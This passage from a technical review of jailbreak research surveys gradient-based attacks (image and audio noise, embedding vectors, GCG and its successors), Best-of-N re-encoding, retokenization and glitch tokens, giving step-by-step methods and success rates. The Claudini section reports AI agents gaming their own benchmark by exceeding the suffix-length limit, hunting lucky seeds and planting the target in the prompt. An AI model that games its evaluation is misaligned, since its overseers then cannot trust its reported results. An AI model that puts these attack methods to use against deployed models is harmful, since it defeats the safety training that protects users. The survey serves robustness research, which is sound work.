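The same method applies to sound, because a recording is also a list of numbers. In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) used Qi and colleagues' 66 sentences to train noise for SALMONN, an open model that adds audio input to Vicuna. They tested the noise on requests that the model normally declined. On requests for the kind of abuse in the training sentences, the best recording succeeded 65% of the time, and the best one with inaudible changes succeeded 55% of the time. Those were the top results of 178 runs, and noise with a strict limit on its loudness averaged 17.7%. Unoptimised random noise succeeded 8% of the time.

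SALMONN contains a speech recogniser, so Gupta and colleagues could read its transcripts of the noise. The transcript of one recording, in which somebody asked for the highest mountain in the world, gradually turned into a statement about hate. Other recordings produced abusive first-person remarks, usually beginning with "I". The model may be processing something like a sentence even though a listener hears only noise.

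These recordings are therefore hard to classify as non-semantic attacks. If the transcribed words worked just as well when spoken aloud, the attack would succeed because of their meaning, and the noise would only hide them from people. But the inaudible changes succeeded in 7% to 40% of cases while leaving the transcripts mostly correct, so hidden speech can't be the whole explanation.

Similar work has continued on other audio models. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) optimises changes to speech, music or sound effects. *GRM* (2026) trains a single change to the spectrogram, which records the strength of each frequency over time, for use with many spoken requests.

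### Embedding vectors

An attacker who runs the model himself can skip the image and the sound and adjust the embeddings directly. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, appended a few adjustable vectors to the embeddings of a harmful request and updated them with

eₖ₊₁ = eₖ − α × sign(∇L(eₖ)).

The embedding attack uses the PGD step without clipping, because the result doesn't have to pass for an ordinary input. It was tested on four open text models, including Llama 2 and Vicuna. On every model, all or nearly all requests produced at least one reply during the optimisation that counted as a success, even when the attack could adjust only one vector. A single set of vectors trained on half of the requests also had a success rate close to 100% on the other half.

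Those near-perfect scores come from a generous count, in which a request counted as broken if any reply generated during the attack passed the main judge, a keyword search. Counting only the reply generated when the target opening first appeared gave a rate of 68.5% on Llama 2. A separate classifier found that most models' replies had become more toxic, so the effect is not just an artefact of the keywords.

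The attack adds little practical threat, because ordinary chat services accept text and files, not vectors, and anyone who holds the weights could remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Schwinn and colleagues did find that their attack took less computation than fine-tuning and was at least as successful. The attack is more useful for measuring how a text-only model behaves when the attacker does not have to search over tokens.

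### Results on newer models

Many of the models above date from 2023, and some recent papers still use them. Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, work at Florida International University, replaced PGD's fixed limit with a penalty. Their attack minimises

(average squared change per pixel) + c × (loss on the target sentences),

where c sets how much visible damage the attacker will accept. On BLIP-2, an automatic classifier flagged 69.2% of outputs as toxic in some way, compared with 33.7% for the clean image and 62.8% for a PGD image limited to 16 levels. On MiniGPT-4 the figure rose from 28.0% to 66.4%. Mia and Amini call their changes imperceptible, but by both of their similarity measures the JaiLIP image was further from the original than the 16-level PGD image was.

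*FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026), the university's own account of the experiment, warns small businesses about open or lightly protected models. The warning is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence about models in use in 2026. Both models it tested run on Vicuna, and the test prompts came from a collection meant to provoke toxic text, so swearing counts as a success whether or not the model would have refused the prompt.

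Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tested several methods on Qwen2-VL, a more recent open model, with full access to its weights. An image made with Qi and colleagues' method succeeded on 0.4% of one set of harmful requests, the same rate as no attack. On another set it lowered the success rate from 18.4% to 1.0%, perhaps because an image tuned on abusive sentences pulls the replies off topic. On the first set, an image combined with a text suffix reached 70.0%. Cui and colleagues' own method, which rewards replies for matching the target's meaning instead of its exact words, reached 72.7%. Their prompt also tells the model how to begin its answer, so a person can read part of the attack. But the same prompt without the image succeeded only 10.2% of the time, so most of the attack's success depended on the image.

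The newest models have so far had less of this testing. *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) tested BAP, which combines an optimised image with a rewritten prompt, on two open models from 2026. It succeeded in 22.0% of cases on Gemma 4 and 39.8% on Qwen3.6. Gallivanone and colleagues made the attacks using a pool of six models that included Qwen3.6 but not Gemma 4, so an attack optimised on each target might do better. An attack that puts the request into the image as disguised but decodable text succeeded in 96.1% of cases on Gemma 4 and 86.1% on Qwen3.6, so attackers may have little reason to use gradients against these models.

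Gradient attacks can also be slow. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports attempts to make Qwen2.5-VL misdescribe pictures. Optimising through the whole model could run for more than 20 minutes without success, while attacking only the vision network took about 100 seconds.

### Whether the training or the channel is at fault

There is a strong case that the 2023 models were vulnerable because of the image channel. MiniGPT-4's developers attached a vision network to a finished Vicuna and left Vicuna's weights unchanged, so it had learned to refuse only from text. It had not been trained to refuse when some of its input vectors resembled no word. Bailey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuning used to add vision to LLaVA had also undone some of Llama 2's safety training, since even an ordinary photograph had a 4% success rate.

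Being able to send a model images is not enough to bypass its safety training, though. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, sent harmful requests to five newer models with an unrelated, harmless picture attached. Most of the models rarely complied, so the picture has to be made for the purpose, at least on these systems.

The added channel also can't explain the embedding results, because Schwinn and colleagues attacked text-only models. Their vectors may have been as foreign to safety training as an image is, since that training covers the points in embedding space that correspond to tokens, and the attack moves freely between and beyond them. But GCG stayed on those points and still succeeded 82% of the time on Bailey and colleagues' LLaVA, against 92% for the best image. Text inputs, which safety training had covered, therefore exposed most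 of the weakness, although LLaVA's fine-tuning may have made it worse there too.

PGD could also make a model recite an arbitrary sentence or say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and that would not show that its knowledge of Paris was shallow. If an attacker can override nearly any behaviour, overriding a refusal is weak evidence about safety training in particular. A better test is whether safety training makes the attack harder, and Carlini and colleagues' measurements of MiniGPT-4 hint that it may not. The version they list as trained with human feedback needed an average image change of 2.71, compared with 2.51 for the version with instruction tuning alone, and the spread within each group was far larger than that gap.

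This fits poor input coverage better than it fits any claim about internal depth. The direct test is to include attack vectors in the training, as some later defences do, and see whether the refusals then hold.

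## Gradient-guided search for text strings

An attacker who can't feed embedding vectors directly to a model needs a string of real tokens. In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which described a search that reliably found adversarial strings for safety-trained models. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), is a small change to AutoPrompt, and many later searches are variations on GCG.

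### Why small steps fail on tokens

Projected gradient descent doesn't carry over from pixels to tokens. Moving a token's embedding slightly produces a vector that matches no token, so an attacker can't type it. Rounding that vector to the nearest token usually gives back the original token. A larger step may reach a different token, but its embedding will rarely lie where the gradient pointed. It can differ from the intended vector in thousands of dimensions, and the loss with the new token may be higher than before.

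Two older methods are meant to get around this. PEZ keeps an unrounded copy of the string, computes the gradient at the nearest real tokens and uses that gradient to update the copy. GBDA treats each position as an adjustable mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Zou and colleagues used both methods to try to make Vicuna-7B print exact strings, and neither succeeded with any of the 100 strings. GBDA was also one of the two searches that did badly in Carlini and colleagues' tests.

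The alternative is to keep to real tokens and change one at a time. With a suffix of twenty tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 possible swaps, and testing each one requires running the model. Testing them all at every step would take far too much computation, so GCG uses the gradient to choose a small fraction to test.

### The affirmative target

The search also needs a numerical objective to minimize. An attacker could write out a complete forbidden answer and look for a suffix that makes it likely, but this has two drawbacks. A request can be answered in many ways, so a model that would comply might still assign that particular wording a low probability. The suffix would also be specific to one request.

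GCG instead uses an affirmative target that agrees and restates the request. For the harmless request "Write a poem about rain", the target would be "Sure, here is a poem about rain". The loss is the same as in the image attacks,

L(x) = −log p(target | x),

where x is now the request with its suffix. The restatement has a purpose. If the target were "Sure" alone, the search might find a suffix that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke", which makes "Sure" likely but discards the request. The rest of the answer is left to the model, which works only if a compliant opening tends to carry it past the point of refusing.

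### One step of the search

A model looks up each token's embedding in a table, which is equivalent to multiplying the table by a one-hot vector. GCG treats the entries of that vector as if they could vary smoothly. The gradient for putting token v at position i is then

g(i, v) = Eᵥ · ∇ᵢL,

where Eᵥ is the embedding of v and ∇ᵢL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding now at position i. A more negative value predicts a lower loss. This is HotFlip's estimate applied to tokens, and it covers all 640,000 swaps at once.

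Each step of GCG then has four parts:

1. At every position in the suffix, shortlist the tokens with the most negative values.
2. Draw a random sample of swaps from all the shortlists together.
3. Run the model on each sampled version and compute its exact loss.
4. Keep the version with the lowest loss and begin again from there.

AutoPrompt, from Shin and colleagues, also uses gradients to estimate the effect of each token swap, then shortlists the most promising swaps and evaluates them exactly. It differs from GCG only in picking one position before each step and limiting replacements to that position, whereas GCG compares swaps at all positions.

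### A worked example

Suppose the request is again "Write a poem about rain" and the target is "Sure, here is a poem about rain". The suffix has three words from a vocabulary of five, and each word has a single number in place of an embedding: fog −1, cup 0, oak 1, jar 2 and elm 6. An invented model adds up the three numbers, counting the middle word twice, to get a total s. Its loss is

L = 0.1 + (s − 4)²/4.

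The search starts from "cup cup cup", where s is 0 and the loss is 4.1. Because the loss is a negative natural logarithm, the target's probability is e⁻⁴·¹, or 1.7%. The slope at this point is −2, so the gradient predicts that every unit added to s will lower the loss by 2. With two words on each position's shortlist, the candidates are:

| Swap | Predicted change in loss | Exact loss | Probability of target |
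|---|---|---|---|
| "elm" in the middle | −24 | 16.1 | 0.00001% |
| "elm" first or last | −12 | 1.1 | 33% |
| "jar" in the middle | −8 | 0.1 | 90% |
| "jar" first or last | −4 | 1.1 | 33% |

The swap that the gradient ranks first, putting "elm" in the middle, is the worst of all twelve possible swaps. The predicted change of −24 is impossible because it would make the loss negative and the probability greater than 1. The slope is accurate only near the starting point, and this swap jumps far past the minimum at s = 4. A search that used only the gradient would make this swap. GCG computes the exact losses and keeps "cup jar cup", which the gradient ranked behind three other swaps.

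AutoPrompt can miss a better result. In this example, it could have reached at most 33% if it had been working on the first or last position at this step.

### How well the gradient ranks swaps

Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, which adds another source of error. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the score g depends on both how closely a swap follows the downhill direction and how far it moves, so a distant token can outrank a better-aligned one. Its method therefore prioritizes direction.

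*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested how well the gradient ranks token swaps on a different task, using GCG to find text that strongly activates chosen internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Among the shortlisted swaps, a high rank made a swap only slightly more likely to help, though the biggest gains came disproportionately from the top ranks. The gradient also undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. It seems useful for ruling out most of the vocabulary, but not for ordering the tokens that remain.

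Chance strongly affects where a search ends up. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated runs from the same starting text, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation seen on ordinary text. GCG samples its swaps at random and considers only one step at a time, so an early swap can change where the search gets stuck.

### One suffix for many requests

To make a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues gave each training request its own affirmative target and loss. At each step they added up the gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, then kept the swap with the lowest total loss. They limited the length of each request's gradient before adding it, so that no single request dominated the sum. They found it better to start with one request and add the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

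The same sum can include losses from several models, as long as the models divide text into the same tokens. Zou and colleagues used this version to make suffixes for commercial chatbots whose weights they did not have.

In the white-box tests, researchers fitted one suffix to 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 others. The search did not use those 100 requests, so success on them means the suffix does more than trigger 25 particular replies.

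### Results with full access

The table gives the success rates in per cent. In the "exact string" test, the prompt consisted only of the optimised tokens, and the model had to print a given harmful string word for word. In the "single request" test, each suffix was optimised for the request it was tested on.

| Model and method | Exact string | Single request | Universal suffix, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
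| Vicuna-7B, GBDA | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7B, PEZ | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 88 | 99 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, PEZ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 35 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG | 57 | 56 | 84 |

On Vicuna, GCG produced the exact target string 88% of the time, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. This is the clearest evidence that GCG is the better search method, because exact matches can be scored without a judge.

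On Vicuna's refusals, though, AutoPrompt did as well as the new search. AutoPrompt dates from 2020, and Carlini and colleagues had succeeded only 8% of the time on the same family of models with ARCA, a refinement of AutoPrompt. The comparison is loose because they had a different task, which was to make the models produce a few words of abuse. Still, it suggests that the affirmative target contributed as much as the new search to breaking Vicuna. The new search mattered more on Llama-2, whose developers had put far more work into safety training. Its universal suffix worked on 84% of new requests to that model, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's.

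Oddly, on Llama-2 the suffix fitted to 25 requests worked on 88% of them, while suffixes fitted to one request each worked on only 56%. This may be because adding up the gradients from many requests cancels some of the noise in each, but Zou and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The 84% also comes from a single suffix. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, ran the universal search ten times on the same Llama-2 model. The ten suffixes worked on an average of 26.7% of new requests, ranging from 0.4% to 55.8%. The lower average doesn't contradict the original result, because they used a smaller search, fewer training requests and a stricter judge. Those differences don't explain the spread as easily, because all ten runs used the same method and requests. Any reported result for one GCG suffix on a well-defended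 model could therefore be from either end of a similar range.

GCG's success rate varies widely among more recent open models. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, attacked three of them and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. GCG succeeded on 62.6% of harmful requests with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% with Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. With a keyword-based judge, the rates for the first two were 93.3% and 68.7%. On a set of harmful programming requests, the rate for GPT-OSS-20B was 12.3%.

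Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack. Their data fit this conclusion, but the three models come from three developers and differ in much more than size. The team also kept the search small to save computing time, and a small search could well be enough for a model with half a billion parameters but not for one with twenty billion, regardless of their safety training.

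### What later methods change

There are now several dozen successors to GCG. Some change the loss, some change how the search moves, and others mainly cut its cost.

The reason to change the loss is that a model can give the compliant opening and then no answer, as Bailey and colleagues found with their images. In Li and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, GCG made the model produce the whole target for 60% of requests, but only 44% of the replies counted as harmful. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 1.1 in which the suffix made the target opening more than 60% likely, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly.

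They replaced the target with the expected score that a judge model gives to the replies,

E[h(y)], with y drawn from p(y | x),

where h(y) is how harmful the judge finds reply y. The attack samples a few replies and compares each one's score with the average of the others. If three replies score 1, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of 1 − 0 = 1, and each of the others gets 0 − ½ = −½. The search then looks for swaps that make the first reply more likely and the other two less likely. At the start every sampled reply is probably a refusal, which gives the method nothing to prefer, so Geisler and colleagues add the usual affirmative reply to the sample.

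Changing only the loss in GCG roughly doubled the success rate on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. On a Llama 3 model protected by circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's activations when it begins to produce harmful text, the rate rose from 2% to 50%. The earlier rate therefore reflected a badly chosen target as well as the defence. However, the new loss rewards strings for satisfying a judge, so the search can also find strings that score well only because the judge is wrong.

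Some methods make a smaller change, keeping the affirmative target and adding to it. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) describes one, DSN, that also makes refusals less likely.

Most changes to the search are meant to keep it from getting stuck. *Breadth Beats Depth* runs several short searches and continues from the most promising results, which is sensible given how much Li and colleagues' ten runs differed. Tan and colleagues sometimes accept a swap that is not the best one, to try to escape a dead end. On Llama-3.2-1B this raised the keyword score from 68.7% to 73.6% but left GPT-4o's score about the same. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) varies where the optimised tokens go, placing them before the request as well as after it.

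*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) uses a diffusion model instead of the gradient shortlist to propose replacements. The model is trained to restore corrupted text, so its replacements tend to fit the surrounding words. The resulting strings are more coherent than GCG's, which makes it harder to tell how they work. A fluent suffix might work through its specific tokens, as a garbled one does, or through its meaning, as a readable pretext does. Rewording the suffix while keeping its meaning would be one way to find out.

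Other methods reduce the computation each step needs. If the gradient ranked swaps perfectly, the search would need only one exact evaluation per step, so a better estimate saves computing time. Li and colleagues improved the estimate by using the structure of these models, in which each block of a layer computes a correction and adds it to a running vector, which otherwise passes through unchanged. They found that the part of the gradient that flows through the corrections often opposed the part that flows straight through. Random token changes also affected the loss mainly through the straight path, so they reduced the part from the corrections. Together with a second adjustment, this raised GCG's success rate on single requests to Llama-2 from 44% to 68% in about 4% of the time.

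*Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) reduces computation by changing only tokens whose own gradient value is positive, meaning that they seem to be raising the loss. In ordinary GCG runs, the winning swaps usually replaced such tokens. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) predicts the gradient instead of computing it with a backward pass. The prediction can be rough because the final choice is still based on exact evaluation. AmpleGCG, another method that *Breadth Beats Depth* describes, trains a generator on suffixes that have already worked and uses it to produce new ones.

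### Search algorithms written by AI agents

*Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wrote programs that search for attack strings. Each program had the same limit on the number of arithmetic operations it could use.

An agent started with the code and results of 33 earlier methods and a script for scoring new ones. It read the results so far, proposed a new method, coded and ran it, and used the outcome to plan the next attempt. In the main experiment, each method had to make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Random tokens have no meaning that a method could exploit, so the score depends on how well the method searches. The agent made 100 attempts, first on Qwen-2.5-7B and then on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B.

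For comparison, Optuna, a standard tuning program, adjusted the settings of the 25 best earlier methods on Qwen, with 100 trials for each. The agent beat the best tuned method by its sixth attempt, and its 82nd method reached a loss of 0.12 on Qwen, less than a tenth of the 1.41 that tuning achieved.

The tenfold figure applies only to one model and the targets the agent was working on. On new random targets, the agent's best methods had an average loss of 1.85 across five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned older method. Their advantage was still large on Qwen (0.27 against 2.24) and on Llama-3-8B, which the agent had not used (0.77 against 2.01). On Llama-2, tuned GCG had a lower loss than the 82nd method (3.05 against 4.49), even though the agent had made more than forty of its attempts on that model.

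The methods also worked on a practical task, which was to make Meta-SecAlign-70B print "Hacked" instead of following the user's harmless instruction. The model's developers had trained it against adversarial inputs so that it would ignore instructions planted in untrusted text. The best tuned older method succeeded in 82% of 50 cases, and the best methods from Claude and from another agent, Kimi K2.6, succeeded in all 50. Each method used the same algorithm as before but searched for new strings on Meta-SecAlign, with full access to its weights. The result concerns planted instructions rather than refusals, but it suggests that a defence can hold against every published search and still fail against a better one. The agents' methods also beat the earlier ones against a safeguard classifier, a model that screens messages for other models.

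Most of the gains came from combining and tuning published ideas. The 82nd method combines Li and colleagues' gradient adjustment with ADC, a 2024 method that starts with a mixture of tokens at each position and gradually forces it towards a single token. Like GBDA, ADC uses a smooth relaxation of text, so this general approach can work even though GBDA failed completely on exact strings in 2023. The few new ideas were mainly ways to free a search that got stuck.

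The agents also depended heavily on the library of 33 methods. Claude's best loss was 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 when it started with only GCG and an internet connection. For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, the best losses were 1.06 and 6.03. When Claude started with only GCG, it still found one of the missing methods online and used it.

Some of the apparent progress came from cheating. In the safeguard experiment, Claude ran out of real improvements and then lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random seeds and started new runs from the best earlier suffix. These tricks lowered the training loss but did not help on new targets. GPT-5.5 noticed within eight attempts that the suffix was long enough to hold the random target, so it could start the search with the answer already in the prompt. The researchers told it to stop and left that version out of the main comparison.

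*Claudini* argues that new defences should have to withstand attacks developed in this way, and that its results are a lower bound on what such agents can do. Both points seem right, since the agents had no easy way to test an idea before building it into a complete attack.

### What success with full access can show

A successful white-box search proves that some string of ordinary tokens can make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The embedding attacks could not prove this. A universal suffix proves the stronger claim that a single gap in the inputs covered by safety training extends across many subjects.

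A string found using a model's weights may not work on other models, and a user without the weights may be unable to find it. Finding one also doesn't show that safety training is unusually fragile, since these searches, like PGD, can force outputs that have nothing to do with refusal. Models differ in how easily they can be forced to produce such outputs. On *Claudini*'s random targets, untuned GCG came closer to forcing the output on Gemma-2-2B, with an average loss of 1.8, than on Qwen-2.5-7B, with an average loss of 7.6. If GCG got past refusals more often on one model than on another, this kind of difference might be the reason, and safety training might have little to do with it.

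A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, as Carlini and colleagues' tests with known solutions had already shown. The same attack on the same model can produce a suffix that works on 0.4% of requests or one that works on 55.8%, and a defence that seemed to stop 98% of attacks stopped only half when Geisler and colleagues changed the attack's loss. Tan and colleagues' 4.0% success rate against GPT-OSS-20B therefore shows that GCG can overcome at least a few of the model's refusals, but not how many more a longer search or a better target could overcome.

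## Random changes and re-encodings without gradients

An attacker who can't compute gradients can still change the form of a request without changing its meaning, then ask again. The change may affect the spelling, the look of the text in an image, the sound of a recording, or only how software splits the text into tokens.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Hughes, Price and colleagues automated this idea in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). Their program randomly alters a request, sends it, and repeats until a judge grades a reply as harmful or the tries run out. In text, it shuffles letters inside words, changes the case of letters, and occasionally replaces a character. "Write a poem about rain" might become "wRIte a pEom aobUt raIn", which a person can still read. For images, it draws the request in random fonts, sizes and colours over coloured blocks. For sound, it varies the speed, pitch and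 volume of a spoken request and adds background noise.

The tests used 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, with up to 10,000 variants of each in text and 7,200 in images and sound. The table gives the success rates for three commercial systems from 2024.

| Model | Text | Images | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% (voice version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | not tested |
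| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

When Hughes and colleagues made each request once in plain text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. Many of the attack's successes needed far fewer than 10,000 tries. With 100 tries per request, it succeeded on 41% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% of those to GPT-4o. The whole GPT-4o run cost about nine dollars.

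Repetition alone explains some of this, because unaltered requests also succeed now and then, but much of it comes from the variation in the input. With 500 tries each, altered text requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as unaltered ones, depending on the model. The attack also worked at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely next token. The drop in its success rate on text ranged from 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus to 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

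### From independent tries to a power law

Hughes and colleagues found that success rose with the number of tries N roughly as

−log(ASR) = a × N⁻ᵇ,

where a and b depend on the model and the type of input. This is much slower than independent tries at a fixed chance would give. If every request had a 1 in 1,000 chance per try, 1,000 tries would succeed 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and 10,000 tries practically always. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single per-try chance that produced the observed 41% after 100 tries would have produced over 99% after 1,000. In fact 22% of the requests were still unbroken after 10,000.

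The slow curve comes from differences in difficulty between requests, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed. Suppose half of the requests have a 1 in 10 chance per try, a quarter have 1 in 100, an eighth have 1 in 1,000, and so on. Each tenfold increase in tries breaks most of one more group, and the groups that remain are half as large in total. The share of unbroken requests is then 65% after 10 tries, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. Halving with every tenfold increase is a power law with b at about 0.3, although within each group failures still shrink exponentially. (When the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost the same number as the failure rate.)

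Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against Hughes and colleagues' data and found that the failure rate for each individual request did fall exponentially. Only Llama 3 8B's average success rate rose faster than a power law. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, this was because the attack succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average's rise.

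Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same spread in *Depth, Not Breadth*, which ran the text attack on three open models, with 100 tries at each of 100 requests. On Gemma 2 9B, 4.3% of all tries succeeded. If every request had been equally likely to break on each try, the attack would have broken about 99% of them, but it broke 62%. It broke 89% on Llama 3.1 8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-7B. These models also date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the commercial systems of late 2026.

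This regularity makes it possible to forecast success rates. From the first 1,000 tries, Hughes and colleagues predicted the text results at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though their predictions tended to be too low for the weaker models. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* predicts the rate at 1,000 tries from only 100, with an error of under two points, compared with about 12 for a naive estimate. The paper also shows why a single-try success rate can mislead. On GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, random changes did worse than the rival ADV-LLM attack on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

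### A few random characters

Far fewer tries can be enough on small open models. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, tested 17 models on 450 harmful requests, with 25 randomly altered versions of each. The models always chose the most likely next token, so only the input varied. On Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2, the attack success rate rose by up to 11 to 21 percentage points compared with the unaltered requests. In one case, one of the 25 tries got an answer from Llama 3.1 8B by changing a single character. Larger models tended to resist the attack better, although the largest Phi 3 model did worse than the smallest.

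Editing, adding or deleting characters inside the request worked better than inserting a string of random characters next to it, sometimes by a factor of two or more. Vega and colleagues suspect this is because edits inside the request change how it splits into tokens. The random strings also serve as a control for GCG. Since they aren't very effective, a GCG suffix must get most of its effect from the search that found it.

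One of their results seems to conflict with Best-of-N. When the models sampled their words at random, adding character changes mostly lowered the success rate, and only deletions raised it on some models. Perhaps 25 tries are too few for the changes to make up for the answers they garble. With 100 tries, Zhang and colleagues got Llama 3.1 8B to comply with 52 of 100 requests by repeating them unaltered and 89 by altering them, which supports Hughes and colleagues.

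### The same text in different tokens

If new token boundaries are what matters, an attacker should be able to change only the boundaries and keep the spelling. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) did this. Llama 3's tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens, always splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which spell the same word. A string of n characters has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible divisions (64 for "penguin") if every fragment is in the vocabulary, and the model trains on only one of them.

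Surprisingly, models can still read text that is split into tokens in an unusual way. Geh and colleagues tested three models on multiple-choice questions and found that accuracy fell only gradually as the split moved further from the usual one. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, draw on earlier research to describe the likely reason. (This is a different Wolf from the one behind the 2023 theorem.) Words in ordinary text are routinely split into fragments, and a model's early layers learn to put them together. Attention, which moves information between positions, gathers the pieces at the last fragment. Later steps turn them into a vector close to the one the model would have had for the whole word.

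Geh and colleagues say the refusals are missing because safety training uses far less data than pretraining, and all of the safety data is split into tokens in the usual way. Wei and colleagues explain Base64 attacks similarly. Geh and colleagues' search starts from the usual split, tries small changes to it, keeps the one that makes an affirmative target most likely, and repeats. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores, which range from 0 to 1.

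| Input | Llama 3 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | OLMo 2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Request with GCG suffix | 0.073 | 0.170 | 0.044 |
| Request in searched tokens | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.214 |

The scores are low in absolute terms, and other attacks did better on Gemma and OLMo. But this attack doesn't change any characters in the request, so a hidden pretext or a suggestive word in a suffix can't explain the rise.

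Random token splits can work without the search. On the 7B version of OLMo 2, Wolf and colleagues got no unsafe answers to the plain requests. Heavily splitting the tokens at random produced unsafe answers on 22.8% of attempts, and searching for a good division raised the rate to 40%. Eight random character substitutions, which also change the spelling, produced unsafe answers to 19.5% of the requests. The exact rates depend on the judge used to identify unsafe answers.

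Wolf and colleagues also measured how much the effect varies from one split to another. Using harmless sentences and the base model, they split one token at a time and recorded how the probability of a chosen continuation changed. The median split lowered that probability by about 10%, and 39% of splits raised it. The most damaging split reduced it by a factor of more than 50. The effects of the splits an attacker tries can therefore vary widely, with a few mattering far more than the rest.

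In practice, this attack needs a system that accepts token IDs directly. An ordinary chat service takes text and splits it into tokens itself, so the user cannot choose the boundaries.

### Glitch tokens

Some tokens make a model behave erratically even in their usual form. *GlitchMiner* (2024) calls these glitch tokens and says the behavior usually occurs because they were rare or missing in the model's training data. Developers build the vocabulary separately, so it can contain strings that rarely appear in that data. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". Such a token can have an abnormal embedding, and a model that receives it may repeat itself or answer a different question.

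Glitch tokens also affect refusal. *GlitchPatch* (2026) tested three models on 1,000 harmful prompts each, with a randomly chosen glitch token in every prompt. The rate of unsafe answers was 30.9% on Mistral-7B, 22.1% on Qwen3.8-27B and 17.3% on Llama 3.1 70B, an average of 23.4%. After a repair that replaces the glitch token with other tokens spelling the same text, the average fell to 6.1%. If the repair does nothing else to make the model refuse, the glitch tokens caused roughly three quarters of the unsafe answers.

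Rarity can't be the full explanation, though. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) found that open models of the time answered harmful requests when one extra space was added to the end of the chat template, the markers that an application puts around the user's message. Many of the other tokens that had this effect were very common in training data. The paper's explanation is that the contexts in which those tokens usually appeared make the model more likely to continue the text instead of refusing.

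### Random search for suffixes

An attacker can also build an adversarial suffix by making random changes and keeping the ones that help. In 2024, Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion published an attack that swaps tokens in a suffix at random and uses the model's output probabilities to decide which swaps to keep. It needs those probabilities but no gradients. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) lists its success rates as 82% of requests on Llama 2 and 95% on Llama 3, compared with 43.9% and 9.0% for GCG. However, the suffix sits inside a long handwritten prompt tailored to the model, so persuasion may account for a good part of that success.

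Nurlanov and colleagues removed the handwritten prompt. Their method, RAILS, is GCG without the gradient shortlist. It starts from a meaningless string, makes a batch of random token swaps, measures the exact loss of each version and continues from the best. On Llama 2, with the same computing budget and suffix length, the basic version of RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, a gap smaller than the margin of error. Gradients are evidently not essential for finding suffixes, at least on this model, which fits Cardoso and colleagues' finding that the gradient is a poor guide to the best swap.

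The full method reached 80% in the same test and 90.2% with a larger budget. Nearly all of the improvement came from how it chooses its final strings. It takes 100 varied candidates from the whole search, runs them on the model, and keeps those that a judge scores as successes, rather than choosing by lowest loss. A new loss function, which emphasizes matching the first words of the target exactly, added only about three points. RAILS in effect ends with a round of Best-of-N, so its headline figure isn't directly comparable with GCG's single-string figure.

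### A noisy boundary or a lenient judge
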